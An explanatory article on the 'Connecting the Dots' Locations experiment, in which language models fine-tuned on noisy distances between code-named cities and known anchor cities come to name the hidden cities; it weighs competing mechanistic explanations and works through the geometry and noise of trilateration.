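# Distance-fact fine-tuning: testing whether a language model works out a location or recalls a known city

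## The experiment with an unnamed city

Distance-fact fine-tuning tests what a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from scattered facts. A researcher replaces the name of a real city, such as Paris, with a meaningless code name, such as "City 50337", and trains a model on short statements of the city's distance and direction from known cities. The statements never give the real name. After training, the researcher asks the model what City 50337 is, and some models correctly answer Paris. They can also name the country and pick out a typical dish.

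Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) described the experiment in *Connecting the Dots* with AI safety in mind. A developer who wants to keep a dangerous fact out of a model can delete every document that states it, but the model may still infer the fact from hints in the remaining documents. The result also leaves open what the training changed inside the model. The model may have used the distances to work out a position on some internal map of the Earth, or it may only have linked the code name to Paris, a very famous city it already knew. It may also have done neither, and instead learned many separate answers that happen to agree with Paris.

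### Fine-tuning, activations and out-of-context reasoning

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes it through a few dozen layers to output a probability for every possible next token. At each layer, the model holds a vector of thousands of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. The weights are the numbers that determine how one layer's activations turn into the next layer's. The weights are fixed once training ends, so only the activations change from prompt to prompt.

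Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of documents. For each document, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the tokens that follow and adjusts the weights slightly to make those tokens more likely. Doing this to every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing resources. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, needs less. It leaves a weight matrix W of d rows and k columns unchanged and trains two thin matrices beside it, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, so that the model computes with W + (α/r)BA, where α is a fixed scaling factor. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used r = 64 to study this kind of training. At that rank, LoRA trains about 524,000 numbers for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix instead of 16.8 million.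 LoRA also makes the effects of fine-tuning easier to study, because everything that fine-tuning added is in BA and a researcher can remove it. However, Treutlein and colleagues trained their models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which gave them no access to the algorithm, so we can't assume that LoRA produced their results.

Out-of-context reasoning is when a model draws a conclusion from facts it saw only in training, without writing out any reasoning before it answers. Berglund and colleagues introduced the term in 2023. They fine-tuned a model on descriptions of fictional chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. When prompted as Pangolin, the model answered in German. Betley and colleagues later found that a model trained on examples of insecure code could report that it writes insecure code, according to the survey of the field in *Generalization to Political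 Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026).

The German-speaking chatbot is a fairly direct case, since a training document states the relevant fact outright. Treutlein and colleagues wanted a case in which no document states the fact, which they call inductive out-of-context reasoning. They define it using a hidden value z. One process, φ_T(z), generates the training documents d₁, …, dₙ, and another, φ_E(z), generates the test questions. The questions differ in form from the documents, so a model can do well on them only by learning z. In the city experiment, z is the hidden place. A single document is not enough to identify it, because a distance of 9,000 km from Seoul fits every point on a circle around Seoul.

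### The training data

The experiment, called Locations, is one of five in the paper. The other four hide the bias of a coin, an arithmetic function, a mixture of two such functions, and the values of Boolean variables.

For Locations, the team took the coordinates of the centres of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos and gave each city a code name, "City" followed by five random digits. One training set covers all five, so each model learns five hidden places at once. The team deliberately chose large, famous cities after an attempt in which fine-tuned GPT-3.5 mistook Ankara for Istanbul.

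The documents compare each hidden place with 500 known cities, called anchor cities, taken from GeoNames, a public database of place names. To choose each anchor, the team drew a country and then took its most populous city not yet in use, because a random draw over all cities would have favoured countries with many entries. Every anchor city lies at least 2,000 km from the hidden place. For Paris, this rules out London, Madrid, Rome and Berlin, and the nearest anchors are about as far away as Istanbul. Without this gap, a model could have relied on a few nearby cities.

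To write a distance document, the team computed the geodesic distance (the shortest path over the Earth's surface) in kilometres, added a random number drawn uniformly from −200 to 200, converted the result to miles in half the cases, and rounded to the nearest hundred. The team added the noise so that the figures would not simply match distances the model had memorised from ordinary web text. One document puts City 50337 at 11,800 km from Santiago, and another puts it at 16,900 km from Sydney. A direction document might state that City 50337 is north of Kinshasa, based on their positions on a Mercator map.

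The dataset has 5,045 documents for each of the five hidden places, or 25,225 in total. For each place, 5,000 documents cover 500 anchor cities, with two types of question per city and five phrasings of each type. Another 40 cover the code names of the other four hidden places in the same way, and the last five are questions about the distance from the hidden place to itself.

By the same arithmetic, 2,525 of the 5,045 documents state distances and 2,520 state directions. Treutlein and colleagues' abstract describes a corpus "consisting only of distances", and others have repeated that description, but a replication based on the abstract would leave out half of the data. Directions are coarse, but they carry no added noise, and "north of Kinshasa" limits a place to latitudes above Kinshasa's. The fine-tuned models also got directions right every time for anchor cities left out of the training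 data. The experiment therefore does not establish that noisy distances alone would have been enough.

The same system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation, precedes every training document and every test question. It describes a GPS company that gives each city in the world a unique ID, and it assigns the model the role of the company's assistant, with access to a database of all the IDs and the cities' real names. So before the first distance appears, the text has already established that City 50337 is a city with a real name that the assistant can look up. The test questions keep to the same fiction, using the wording "What city encodes to City 50337?" instead of "What is City 50337?" This setup doesn't reveal which city it is, but it matters for interpreting the results because it limits the possible answers to real cities and excludes a spot in open country.

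Ten copies of GPT-3.5 (gpt-3.5-turbo-0125) and five of GPT-4 (gpt-4-0613) were trained this way. Each run had its own code names, anchor cities and phrasings, and made one pass through the data in batches of 32, or about 790 weight updates. Only the answers contributed to the training signal. No training document included a question about a city's name, country or food.

### Distances to cities outside the training data

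The simplest test repeats the training task with anchor cities that the model had not seen paired with the code name in the question. For each question, Treutlein and colleagues drew 100 answers, took the median of those that ended in a unit of length, and compared it with the true distance. A run's score is the median error over 500 questions, 100 for each hidden place.

For anchor cities more than 2,000 km away, the GPT-3.5 models were off by 283 km on average and the GPT-4 models by about 180 km. These errors are a few per cent of the distances, which range from 2,000 to nearly 20,000 km. Noise in the training data cannot explain all of this error, since a uniform error of up to 200 km either way averages 100 km, and taking the median of 100 answers should reduce some of the scatter.

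GPT-3.5 did much worse on questions about closer places. These were anchor cities less than 2,000 km away and, as a separate case, the hidden city itself, where the question is how far City 50337 is from Paris and the right answer is zero. The team suggests that the models probably have trouble producing distances unlike those in training. This is plausible because, given the 2,000 km gap and the noise, the smallest distance to an anchor city that could appear in the data is 1,800 km (1,100 miles). GPT-4 did better on near cities, though it had trained under the same restriction.

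The GPT-3.5 models that often name City 50337 as Paris also estimate the distance between City 50337 and Paris poorly. Their names and distances are inconsistent in a way that would not be expected from a person who had worked out the answer.

### Names, countries and dishes

When asked to name the city in their own words, the GPT-3.5 models gave the right name 56% of the time. This figure is based on 100 sampled answers per question, excluding refusals and treating variants such as "New York" and "New York City" as the same. Each run has only five such questions, one for each hidden place. A mean of 56% could therefore come from naming each city a little more than half the time, or from naming three almost always and two almost never.

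To interpret the 56%, we need to know how often a model would answer "Paris" anyway. A model that hasn't been fine-tuned can't provide this baseline because it mostly refuses to identify an unfamiliar code name. Treutlein and colleagues instead used the fine-tuned model's average probability of answering "Paris" across all questions of the same type, including those about the other four code names. A model that always answered "Paris" would score 100% on both the Paris question and the baseline, whereas one that named every hidden city correctly would have a baseline of 20%, because "Paris" is the right answer for one code name in five. The fine-tuned models did clearly better than their baselines.

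The remaining questions are mostly multiple choice, with one right option and four wrong ones. The team asked each question with the options in all 120 possible orders and recorded the probability the model gave to the correct letter. How hard a question is depends on the wrong options. The wrong options for Paris were as follows.

| What the question asks for | Wrong options |
|---|---|
| Country, against those of the other hidden places | Brazil, Japan, United States, Nigeria |
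| Country, against very populous ones | China, India, Indonesia, United States |
| Country, against close ones | Netherlands, Luxembourg, Germany, United Kingdom |
| City, against close capitals | Amsterdam, Luxembourg, Berlin, London |
| City, against others in the same country | Marseille, Toulouse, Lyon, Nice |
| Common dish (boeuf bourguignon), against those of close countries | Beef Wellington, Gromperekichelcher, kaassoufflé, Butterkuchen |
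| Which code name is in France (the "reversal" question) | The other four code names |

The close countries in the table are deliberately neighbours of Belgium. Models favoured whichever country lay in the middle of the other countries listed, so they could have guessed France from a list of its neighbours.

When the wrong options were foods from nearby countries, GPT-3.5 gave the correct food an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for random guessing. GPT-4 had listed 20 common foods per country, and the team kept those that GPT-3.5 could match to the right country. To answer, the model has to get from the code name to a country and from the country to its food, and it writes down neither step. It doesn't need to identify the city, so a model that had worked out only that the city was somewhere in France would do just as well.

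The same-country question should be the most precise test in the set, because knowing the country isn't enough to answer it and Lyon is only about 400 km from Paris. Treutlein and colleagues report that the models could still pick the right city. But all five hidden places are the largest city in their country, so a model could also answer correctly by picking the most famous option. The multiple-choice baseline is the model's performance on the same question before fine-tuning, which would show whether it already preferred Paris. It would not show a preference that appears only after fine-tuning has taught the model to treat code names as real places and answer. A stricter control would be to ask a fine-tuned model the same question about a code name that never occurred in its training.

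The reversal question matters because of an earlier finding, called the Reversal Curse, that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often cannot answer questions that start from B. The paper's printed example for cities repeats the wording of the forward question, apparently by mistake, but the example for countries shows what was meant. In a LessWrong forum post about the paper, the team guessed that fine-tuning gives the code name an internal representation that encodes the hidden value. They added that the truth could not be quite so simple, in part because the models could also go from a value to its code name. However, this argument from reversal may be weaker than it looks.

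The prompt lists all five code names, so a model can go from each name to its country and choose the one that matches. Asking for the code name of the hidden city in France without listing the options would be a harder test.

GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on the questions about names and countries. The team had chosen its training settings using only GPT-3.5, so that choice does not explain GPT-4's better results. Model size may not explain them either, because OpenAI could have used a different architecture or fine-tuning method for each model.

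In the discussion under the LessWrong post, a member of the team said that the models learn the training task far more reliably than they learn to state the hidden value. In another exchange there, about the arithmetic functions task, one of the researchers compared how well each model computed values of each function outside the training range with how well it wrote down the function's definition, and found a correlation of only about 0.16. It would be easy to run the same comparison for Locations, using each model's distance errors and the names it gives.

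### The same facts in the prompt

Treutlein and colleagues also tested in-context learning, which puts the facts in the prompt instead of training the model on them. They placed 10, 100 or 200 of the training documents before each question. They chose documents about the hidden place in question, except for the reversal questions, which this would have made trivial, and they favored the most populous anchor cities. The model had to answer without writing out its reasoning. GPT-3.5 did no better than its baseline on any of the questions, and going from 10 documents to 200 helped little or not at all. GPT-4o, a newer model tested only on the distance and free-form questions, did better than GPT-3.5 but did not match the results of fine-tuning.

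From this failure, the researchers argue that the fine-tuned models probably do not answer a question by recalling a batch of training documents and working out the city from them. A model that cannot identify the city with 200 distances in its prompt is unlikely to do so from distances it only partly remembers. More likely, the model did the inference during training and already has some result when it is tested. The argument seems sound as far as it goes, though the team chose its tasks to show what fine-tuning could do and did not try to optimize the prompts. The argument also leaves open what kind of result the model has.

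Newer models may also have this weakness with prompts. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave models new meanings and patterns defined only in the prompt. Open-weight models had trouble using them even when their activations encoded them, and the best closed reasoning models were also unreliable. The tasks did not involve geography, so the comparison is only loose.

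### How old the evidence is

The two main models were old by 2026 standards. The GPT-4 version dates from June 2023 and the GPT-3.5 version from January 2024, and figures such as 56% apply only to those models. The paper includes a check on Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, but for the task with Boolean variables, not for Locations. The team could see only the GPT models' answers and probabilities, not their activations or weights.

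Wang and colleagues reran Locations on Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight Google model from 2025, with partial success, and reported detailed results for Tokyo. This model is newer and researchers can inspect its internals, but it too is more than a year old, and results for one city are limited evidence for a claim about maps.

Much of the evidence therefore has to come from the original answers, and nearly all of them concern a place the model had already seen many times under its real name. Ordinary training had already taught it the country, the food and the rough distance from Paris to Lima. If the roughly 790 updates only made "City 50337" work as another name for Paris, which of these results would be different?

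## The competing explanations and what each predicts

A model that treated "City 50337" as another name for Paris would give Paris's distances, place the city in France and pick boeuf bourguignon. At least two other explanations of the training predict most of the same answers.

Whether the model "triangulated" the city involves three separate questions, and a model could triangulate in one of these senses but not the others. The first is whether the model stores a link to a city or a point on a map at the code name. The second is whether it computes a distance from two positions or recalls it. The third is whether the fitting of distances to a place happens over many weight updates or inside the model while it answers a question.

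### What a training document can change

One training document gives the distance from City 50337 to Santiago as 11,800 km. Fine-tuning adjusts the model to make "11,800" more likely, and several different changes to the weights would do this.

Entity retrieval is the hypothesis that fine-tuning links the code name to one city the model already knows. The model can already produce roughly the right distance from Paris to Santiago, so making the activations at "City 50337" more like those at "Paris" makes the right answer more likely. A change towards London would help just as much, because Paris and London are about 11,650 and 11,670 km from Santiago. Other documents distinguish the two, such as those about Istanbul, which is about 250 km closer to Paris than to London. Over the whole dataset, changes towards Paris add up, while changes towards any other city partly cancel out. On this hypothesis,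 the early layers of the trained model turn the code name into something close to "Paris", and the later layers process it as they would if the prompt had contained the real name. The model's answers about the country, the food and the distances all come from what it learned before fine-tuning.

Coordinate placement is the hypothesis that fine-tuning gives the code name a position on an internal map, whether or not a known city lies there. For this to work, some directions in the model's activations must act like latitude and longitude for any place name, so that training can adjust the code name's position directly. Let x be that position, aᵢ the position of anchor city i, yᵢ the stated distance and d(x, aᵢ) the distance over the Earth's surface. In an idealised version, training reduces the error

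E(x) = Σᵢ (d(x, aᵢ) − yᵢ)²

Each document then moves x along the great circle between it and the anchor city, towards the anchor if the current distance is too long and away if it is too short. The movements from different anchors balance near the place that best fits all the distances. The loss in real training is based on token probabilities, not squared kilometres, but an update that corrects the number could have much the same effect. To answer a new distance question, the model takes one position from the code name and another from the anchor city, and computes the distance between them. To name the city, it must also go from a position to a name, a step that no training document exercises.

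Distance lookup is the hypothesis that the model stores a separate answer for each anchor city or region and doesn't represent a single location for City 50337. Training on the Santiago document would then strengthen only the association between the pair "City 50337 and Santiago" and the number 11,800, without changing the answer for Sydney. When asked about Valparaíso, which is about 100 km from Santiago, the model would give Santiago's answer or something near it.

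A rough calculation suggests that copying the distance of the nearest anchor city could explain errors as small as GPT-4's on new anchor cities, which are about 180 km. The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land, so 500 anchor cities scattered over it at random would have about 300,000 square kilometres each. A new city would typically lie about 250 km from the nearest anchor, and a model that copied that anchor's distance would have a median error of about 150 km, before counting the noise in the data. The real anchors are distributed two or three per country, whatever its size, so copying would work worse in Russia than in Europe, and the overall error would depend on which cities the test used. Still, accurate answers about new anchor cities are weaker evidence for a single location than they seem.

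GPT-3.5's poor answers about nearby places also fit distance lookup, since the fine-tuning data included no short distances for the model to store. But the team's explanation for the poor answers would work under any of the accounts.

Distance lookup doesn't easily explain how a model could name the city, because nothing connects a list of distances to the word "Paris" or to French food. A model that had only the list would have to recall many entries and find the city that fits them all without writing out any steps, and GPT-3.5 could not do this even with 200 of the documents in its prompt. Lookup alone is therefore a poor explanation of the cases in which a model named the city, though it could still be a good explanation of those in which a model gave decent distances and the wrong name.

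### Triangulation in training and in the forward pass

A forward pass is one run of a text through the model's layers, ending in probabilities for the next token. A navigator fixes a ship's position by plotting several distances on the same chart, but no forward pass in the fine-tuning experiment included more than one distance or direction. Each training document states one, and the test questions state none. A batch of 32 documents contains an average of about six on each hidden place, half of which state distances, but the model processes each document separately. The training program combines the facts only afterwards, when it uses the whole batch to make one change to the weights.

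So if anything fits a location to the distances, it is probably the sequence of roughly 790 fine-tuning updates. In that case, "triangulates" can accurately describe the training but not the forward pass, which only has to retrieve a result already stored in the weights. *Connecting the Dots* reaches this conclusion from the failure of the prompted models. Before co-writing that paper, Evans (2023) had raised the general possibility, in his talk *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, that fine-tuning derives a conclusion in advance, so the model needs only a single retrieval to answer.

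Both explanations predict that the updates will gradually settle on Paris, so showing that they do does not favour coordinate placement over entity retrieval. In both cases, training searches for the place that best fits the distances. The search is limited to known cities under entity retrieval but can cover the whole globe under coordinate placement.

The test also depends on the model answering without written reasoning. If the model can write first, it can recall a few distances, write them down and work out the city from them, so its answer reveals little about what a single forward pass does. Answering directly and answering after written reasoning can rely on different parts of a model. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) reports experiments on Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Erasing a "rank direction", a direction in the activations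 that tracks the order of items such as countries by population, made the model worse at ordering items from memory but no worse after written reasoning. Disabling the attention heads that read the context (components that carry information from one token to another) had roughly the opposite effect.

### Links with coordinates and points with famous names

Even if training did link the code name to Paris, the model still has to get from Paris to 11,800 km. It might recall the distance from web pages that state it, or later layers might compute it from coordinates in the activations for Paris. If later layers compute it, the model does use an internal map, but the code name has no separate position on that map, so the model uses the position of Paris.

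There is some evidence that language models represent the coordinates of cities they see named. *More than Correlation* (2023) studied DeBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, and found that a linear map could convert its activations for city names into latitudes and longitudes. A non-linear map did so more accurately. Earlier work had reported similar correlations, but this study also edited the spatial information to see whether the model's performance changed. Accuracy fell when the edits made the internal positions match the real ones less well. This makes it plausible that a much larger model also has coordinates for Paris and uses them, though it does not establish that such a model computes distances from them.

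More recent work points the other way. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) tested whether models form something like the cognitive maps that animals are thought to use to navigate. Models with more than about ten billion parameters inferred unstated relationships, including for made-up names. But they mainly stored relationships as links between pairs and combined them afterwards, instead of placing everything in one coordinate system in advance.

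If distances learned in fine-tuning work in the same way, a model could answer about Valparaíso by combining two links, one from the code name to Santiago and one from Santiago to Valparaíso. This would be a more capable version of distance lookup, and its answers would closely resemble those of a model using a map. I suggest this only as a possibility, because relational reasoning tasks are fairly different from Locations.

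The opposite mixture is also possible. Training may give the code name its own position, and the model may then name the famous city nearest to it. For example, GPT-3.5 identified Ankara as Istanbul even when the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. The team attributes this to a bias towards famous cities left over from ordinary training, and adds that the models could tell London from Paris but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city.

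The model could answer "Istanbul" because it formed a link to the wrong city or because it has the correct position but the wrong name. To distinguish these cases, one can ask the model for distances to many anchor cities outside its training data and find the point on the globe that best fits its answers, called the implied location. If the implied location is Istanbul, the model has mistaken Ankara for Istanbul, whereas if it is Ankara, about 350 km away, only the name is wrong. The paper's account of the Ankara attempt reports the name but not the distances.

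### The forum argument that fine-tuning only builds a link

In their forum post, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues gave a second reason, besides the reversal questions, why their guess about a learned representation of the code name was slightly too simple. The models could use a name with or without a space in front of it, even though the space can change its tokens.

Another of the paper's tasks, Mixture of Functions, has no variable name. Models trained on examples from two unnamed arithmetic functions did poorly in absolute terms at identifying the two functions, but better than the baseline. Some of this learning can therefore happen without a name, though the team thinks the models probably still associated what they learned with the format of the prompt.

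Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gave a simpler account in the comments, using the example of a model trained on inputs and outputs of an unnamed function f that subtracts 176. In his account, the earliest layers take in "f(…)", slightly later layers reach a state that amounts to "the idea of the function x-176", and the remaining layers produce whatever suits that idea. An ordinary model can already talk about subtracting 176, so the last step exists before fine-tuning, and he thought fine-tuning builds only the connection from f to the idea. At first f activates every such idea slightly and at random, and each update strengthens its connection to the useful one. He doubted that this should be called "reasoning".

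Another commenter found it striking that a model could write out a definition after fine-tuning that required only numbers as output. Byrnes replied that this was no coincidence, because ordinary training had already taught the model to put the idea into words. Similarly, once the code name leads to the idea of Paris, the model would need no further training to produce "France".

Wang and colleagues later proposed a version of this as a hypothesis, which they call fuzzy. They suggest that the base model already represents the concept and has circuits that use it, and that fine-tuning finds a vector that moves the activations towards it. The vectors they trained usually did not match the difference between the activations for the real concept and those for its code name, so the link need not be a copy of the famous city's representation.

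The argument more or less supports entity retrieval for a city like Paris, but it could also support coordinate placement, because Byrnes did not think that the model must have met the particular concept before. His example was "Gandalf as a Martian pirate", which a model can discuss although nobody is likely to have written about it. A model can presumably also discuss a point in the Atlantic 1,000 km west of Lisbon. If fine-tuning can reach the idea of that point, it can link the code name to a position where no city lies, which is coordinate placement. The argument makes it less likely that fine-tuning creates new machinery for geography, but provides little evidence about whether the existing machinery works with cities or with points.

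### Predicting without being able to name

A member of the team agreed in reply that Byrnes's explanation could work, but noted that models are not equally reliable at learning the training task and stating the hidden value. If a single link explained both abilities, we might expect models to succeed at both or fail at both.

In one researcher's check on the arithmetic task, Functions, scores for predictions outside the training range (inputs from −99 to 98) had a correlation of about 0.16 with scores for written definitions, which suggests that the two often do not go together. Squaring that correlation shows that one score accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the other. Rescaling the scores made little difference.

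The researcher then looked at one model's answers for the function 1.75x. The model predicted well for inputs inside the training range and badly for inputs below it. Its definitions included x * 2, x * 1.5, x * 3.5 and x * 15.72, and none in the printed sample was 1.75x. Several answers were just the text Python displays when a program prints a function instead of calling it. The model's predictions fitted the true function much better than they fitted its own definitions.

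This suggests that naming and predicting are partly separate abilities. A model can predict well and still be unable to name what it has learned, so a wrong name for a hidden city should not count as proof that the model has the wrong place. Coordinate placement explains this easily, because getting from a position to a name takes an extra step. Entity retrieval needs an added assumption to explain it, for instance that a weak link to Paris is enough to predict distances, which the model practised thousands of times, but not to produce the name, which it never practised.

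I would be careful with the figure of 0.16, though, because it comes from a quick check in a forum thread. The researcher had to pick out a case where the predictions were not already perfect, and if many cases were perfect, that alone would make the correlation low. Some of the bad predictions may also be multiplication mistakes by a model that had the right function. And 1.75x is not famous the way Paris is, so naming may work differently for cities.

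### Tests that could separate the accounts

Using Paris as the hidden place cannot distinguish these explanations, because the hidden place and the nearest famous city are the same point. The model would give the same distances whether it links the code name to Paris, assigns it a position at Paris, or uses a list of distances that the team computed from Paris. Looking inside the model does not help much either. Researchers can fit a linear probe, a linear map from activations to coordinates, on known cities and then apply it to the code name. If the probe returns the coordinates of Paris, these may belong to the code name itself or to the city the model recalls from it.

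The two explanations predict different results for an obscure town. The pull index is 0 if the implied location is at the town's true place and 1 if it is at the nearest famous city. The index is undefined for Paris because the true place is already the famous city. Entity retrieval predicts a high index for an obscure town, unless the model knows the town well enough to link the code name to it. That exception doesn't apply to a point in the empty ocean, where there is no town to know.

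Neither place helps much to distinguish coordinate placement from distance lookup, since a model that copies from nearby anchors will also give distances that roughly fit the true point. One way to tell them apart is to leave a whole continent out of the training data and then ask about its cities. Another is to train on contradictory distances, for instance by measuring distances to Asian cities from one place and distances to American cities from another. A model that stores separate answers can learn both sets, but a model with one position for the code name can't fit both exactly.

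A researcher could intervene by erasing the directions that carry coordinates, much as the Qwen experiment erased the direction for rank. If the model has only a position for the code name, it should then fail questions about the country and the food as well as the distances, but if it has linked the code name to Paris, it should still answer the questions about country and food. Erasing the same directions on prompts that contain the word "Paris" would serve as a control, since the erasure might damage the model in other ways.

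The table gives the predictions for each account in its pure form.

| Test | Entity retrieval | Coordinate placement | Distance lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous city | Distances fit the city, and the model names it | Distances fit the city; the model names it if it can get from a position to a name | Distances fit the city; the name is a guess |
| Obscure town | Distances fit a better-known city nearby (pull index near 1), and the model gives that city's name | Distances fit the town (pull index near 0), whatever name the model gives | Distances fit the town for anchors near those in training; the name is a guess |
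| Empty ocean point | Distances fit a coastal or island city, or the model never learns the data well | Distances fit the ocean point | Distances fit the ocean point for anchors near those in training, and become unreliable far from them |
| Contradictory distances | Distances fit one known city, with large errors on the data that disagree with it | Distances fit one compromise point, with errors throughout | The model learns both sets, and no single point fits its answers |
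| Coordinate probe at the code name | Returns the position of the linked city | Returns the position that best fits the training data | Returns nothing useful |
| Erasing the coordinate directions | Country and food survive; distances fail only if the model computes them | Distances, country and food all fail | Distances survive |

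## How precisely the distances fix a location

GPT-3.5 could have mistaken Ankara for Istanbul because the training distances were too vague to separate the two cities, or because the model failed to use them. Working out what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the same distances helps to tell which. This reasoner knows exactly where every anchor city is, makes no arithmetic mistakes and has no bias towards famous cities. If even this reasoner could not find the hidden place, the distances would be too vague.

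### From distances to a point

The great-circle formula relates the distance d between two places to their latitudes φ and longitudes λ:

cos(d/R) = sin φ₁ sin φ₂ + cos φ₁ cos φ₂ cos(λ₁ − λ₂)

R is the radius of the Earth, about 6,371 km. The formula treats the Earth as a perfect sphere, which makes distances wrong by up to about 0.5%.

Solving this for an unknown place looks awkward, but it becomes much easier if each place is a unit vector, an arrow of length 1 from the centre of the Earth. The vector for a place at latitude φ and longitude λ is (cos φ cos λ, cos φ sin λ, sin φ). The dot product of two such vectors, which multiplies them component by component and adds the results, equals the right-hand side of the formula. So if u is the vector of an anchor city and x is the vector of the hidden place, then

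u · x = cos(d/R)

The anchor city and the distance are known, so this is a linear equation in the three components of x. It describes a plane that cuts the globe along a circle, and the hidden place lies on that circle.

A second anchor city gives a second plane. The two planes meet in a line, which normally passes through the Earth's surface at two points. These points are mirror images across the great circle through both anchors. The distance to a third anchor determines which point is right, unless that anchor lies on the same great circle and is therefore equally far from both. Three anchors that do not share a great circle give three independent equations, which have exactly one solution. Surveyors call this method trilateration and reserve "triangulation" for methods that use angles.

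Suppose that the hidden place is Paris and the anchors are New York, Tokyo and Sydney. The exact distances give these equations for x = (x₁, x₂, x₃):

| Anchor city | Distance from Paris | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 5,837 km | 0.209x₁ − 0.729x₂ + 0.652x₃ = 0.609 |
| Tokyo | 9,712 km | −0.619x₁ + 0.526x₂ + 0.583x₃ = 0.046 |
| Sydney | 16,960 km | −0.728x₁ + 0.400x₂ − 0.557x₃ = −0.887 |

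The distances to New York and Tokyo alone leave two candidates, Paris and a spot in the Pacific at about 12°N, 125°W, roughly 2,000 km from the Mexican coast. The Pacific spot is only about 10,240 km from Sydney, so the third distance rules it out. It would also have been ruled out under the system prompt's rule that every code name stands for a city.

Solving the three equations gives x = (0.657, 0.027, 0.753), a point in the centre of Paris. Its latitude is the angle whose sine is 0.753, or 48.9°N, and its longitude is the angle whose tangent is 0.027/0.657, or 2.4°E.

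The distances in the training documents are less exact. One document lists City 50337 as 16,900 km from Sydney. With that figure and the other two distances rounded to 5,800 and 9,700 km, the three planes meet about 50 km below the Earth's surface, directly under a place in Normandy about 80 km north-west of Paris. Three inexact distances are therefore enough to find the right part of France, and the remaining distances can reduce the error.

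### How far noise moves the point

The random error of up to 200 km either way has a standard deviation of 200/√3, or about 115 km. Rounding to the nearest 100 km adds an independent error with a standard deviation of about 29 km. The square root of the sum of their squares gives a typical error of about 119 km for distances in kilometres. For distances in miles it is about 124 km, because rounding to the nearest hundred miles is coarser.

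Engineers who locate mobile phones from their distances to base stations have the same problem. Schloemann, Dhillon and Buehrer (2015), in *A Tractable Metric for Evaluating Base Station Geometries in Cellular Network Localization*, use a standard result that separates the position error into two factors. One is σ, the typical error in each distance. The other is the geometric dilution of precision (GDOP), which depends only on the directions of the stations:

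position error = σ × GDOP

GDOP = √L / √(Σ sin²(θⱼ − θᵢ))

Here L is the number of stations, θᵢ is the bearing of station i, and the sum covers every pair of stations. Two stations in the same direction, or in opposite directions, add nothing to the sum because they measure the position along the same line. Two stations at right angles add the most. If the bearings are spread evenly around the compass, the GDOP is 2/√L. *Target Localization Accuracy Gain in MIMO Radar Based Systems* (2008) gives the same value as the lowest GDOP possible for any placement of satellites around a target.

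This formula comes from flat geometry, but it also works on a globe for small errors. Moving the hidden place by s kilometres, at an angle θ to the direction of an anchor city, changes the distance to that anchor by about s cos θ, however far away the anchor is. An anchor 10,000 km away therefore fixes the position about as well as one 500 km away if both distances have the same noise.

For 500 anchor cities, the position error is 119 × 2/√500, or about 10.6 km. That is precise enough to distinguish Paris from every other large city in France, though not from Boulogne-Billancourt, a suburb about 8 km from the centre. The direction documents could only reduce this error.

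The estimate assumes that the anchors' bearings are evenly spread. Those of real anchor cities are not quite even, because the cities' positions depend on where the world's countries are. But even if all 500 anchors lay within a single quarter of the compass, the error would still be only about 14 km.

The assumption that the noise is independent matters more. The dataset contains five phrasings of each distance question, and *Connecting the Dots* does not make clear whether each phrasing gets its own random error. If it does, there are 2,500 independent distances for each hidden place, and the position error falls to about 5 km. If all five share one error, they give little more information than a single distance, and the figure of 10.6 km applies. Counting them as independent would then overstate the precision by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. Shared errors matter much more in small samples,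 where ten documents might contain only two independent distances.

The noise has hard limits, so an ideal reasoner who knew this could rule out some places and do somewhat better than 10 km. However, the spherical formula can be off by 0.5%, which is 50 km in a distance of 10,000 km, and such errors do not average out like random noise. To reach a precision of 10 km, the reasoner would have to use a formula that allows for the Earth's flattened shape.

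### Ankara and Istanbul

*Connecting the Dots* attributes the models' confusion of Ankara with Istanbul to a bias towards famous cities, and their success in telling London from Paris fits that explanation. London and Paris are about 344 km apart, and Ankara and Istanbul about 350 km, so distances with the same noise should separate the two pairs about equally well. The difference in results therefore probably has more to do with the cities' fame than with how close they are. But the paper gives no scores for either pair and doesn't describe how the team made the comparison.

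We can calculate how well the data separate Ankara from Istanbul, assuming the Ankara data had the same noise as the published dataset. Some anchor cities are much more useful for this than others. London is about 2,830 km from Ankara and 2,500 km from Istanbul, a difference of 330 km. Kinshasa is about 5,230 km from both, so a document about Kinshasa doesn't help distinguish them.

In general, if the anchor lies at an angle θ to the line between the two cities, the two distances differ by about 350 |cos θ| km. Leaving rounding aside, a stated distance is within 200 km of the true distance from Ankara. It is also within 200 km of the distance from Istanbul with probability

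1 − 350 |cos θ| / 400

One noisy distance to London leaves Istanbul possible with a probability of about 17%. The average of |cos θ| over all directions is 2/π, so the average probability is 1 − 0.875 × 2/π, or about 44%. The probability that ten independent distances all leave Istanbul possible is 0.44¹⁰, or about 0.03%.

Rounding makes it slightly harder to rule out a wrong city, because a stated distance can then be up to 250 km from the true one. The two probabilities rise to about 56% and 0.3%. With 500 anchor cities, the chance that Istanbul fits all the stated distances is effectively zero, with or without rounding. An ideal reasoner would place the hidden city within about 10 km of Ankara, so the data did not cause the error.

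A prior in the strict statistical sense cannot explain the bias either. Suppose a reasoner initially believes that Istanbul is a million times more likely than Ankara, and treats the noise as normally distributed with a standard deviation of 119 km. Each distance multiplies the odds in favour of Ankara by about 9 on average, so about seven distances would overturn the initial belief. If the bias persists after hundreds of distances, fine-tuning must have failed to give the evidence its proper weight. The team's explanation is still plausible if "prior" only means that training reaches a famous city more easily than a less famous one.

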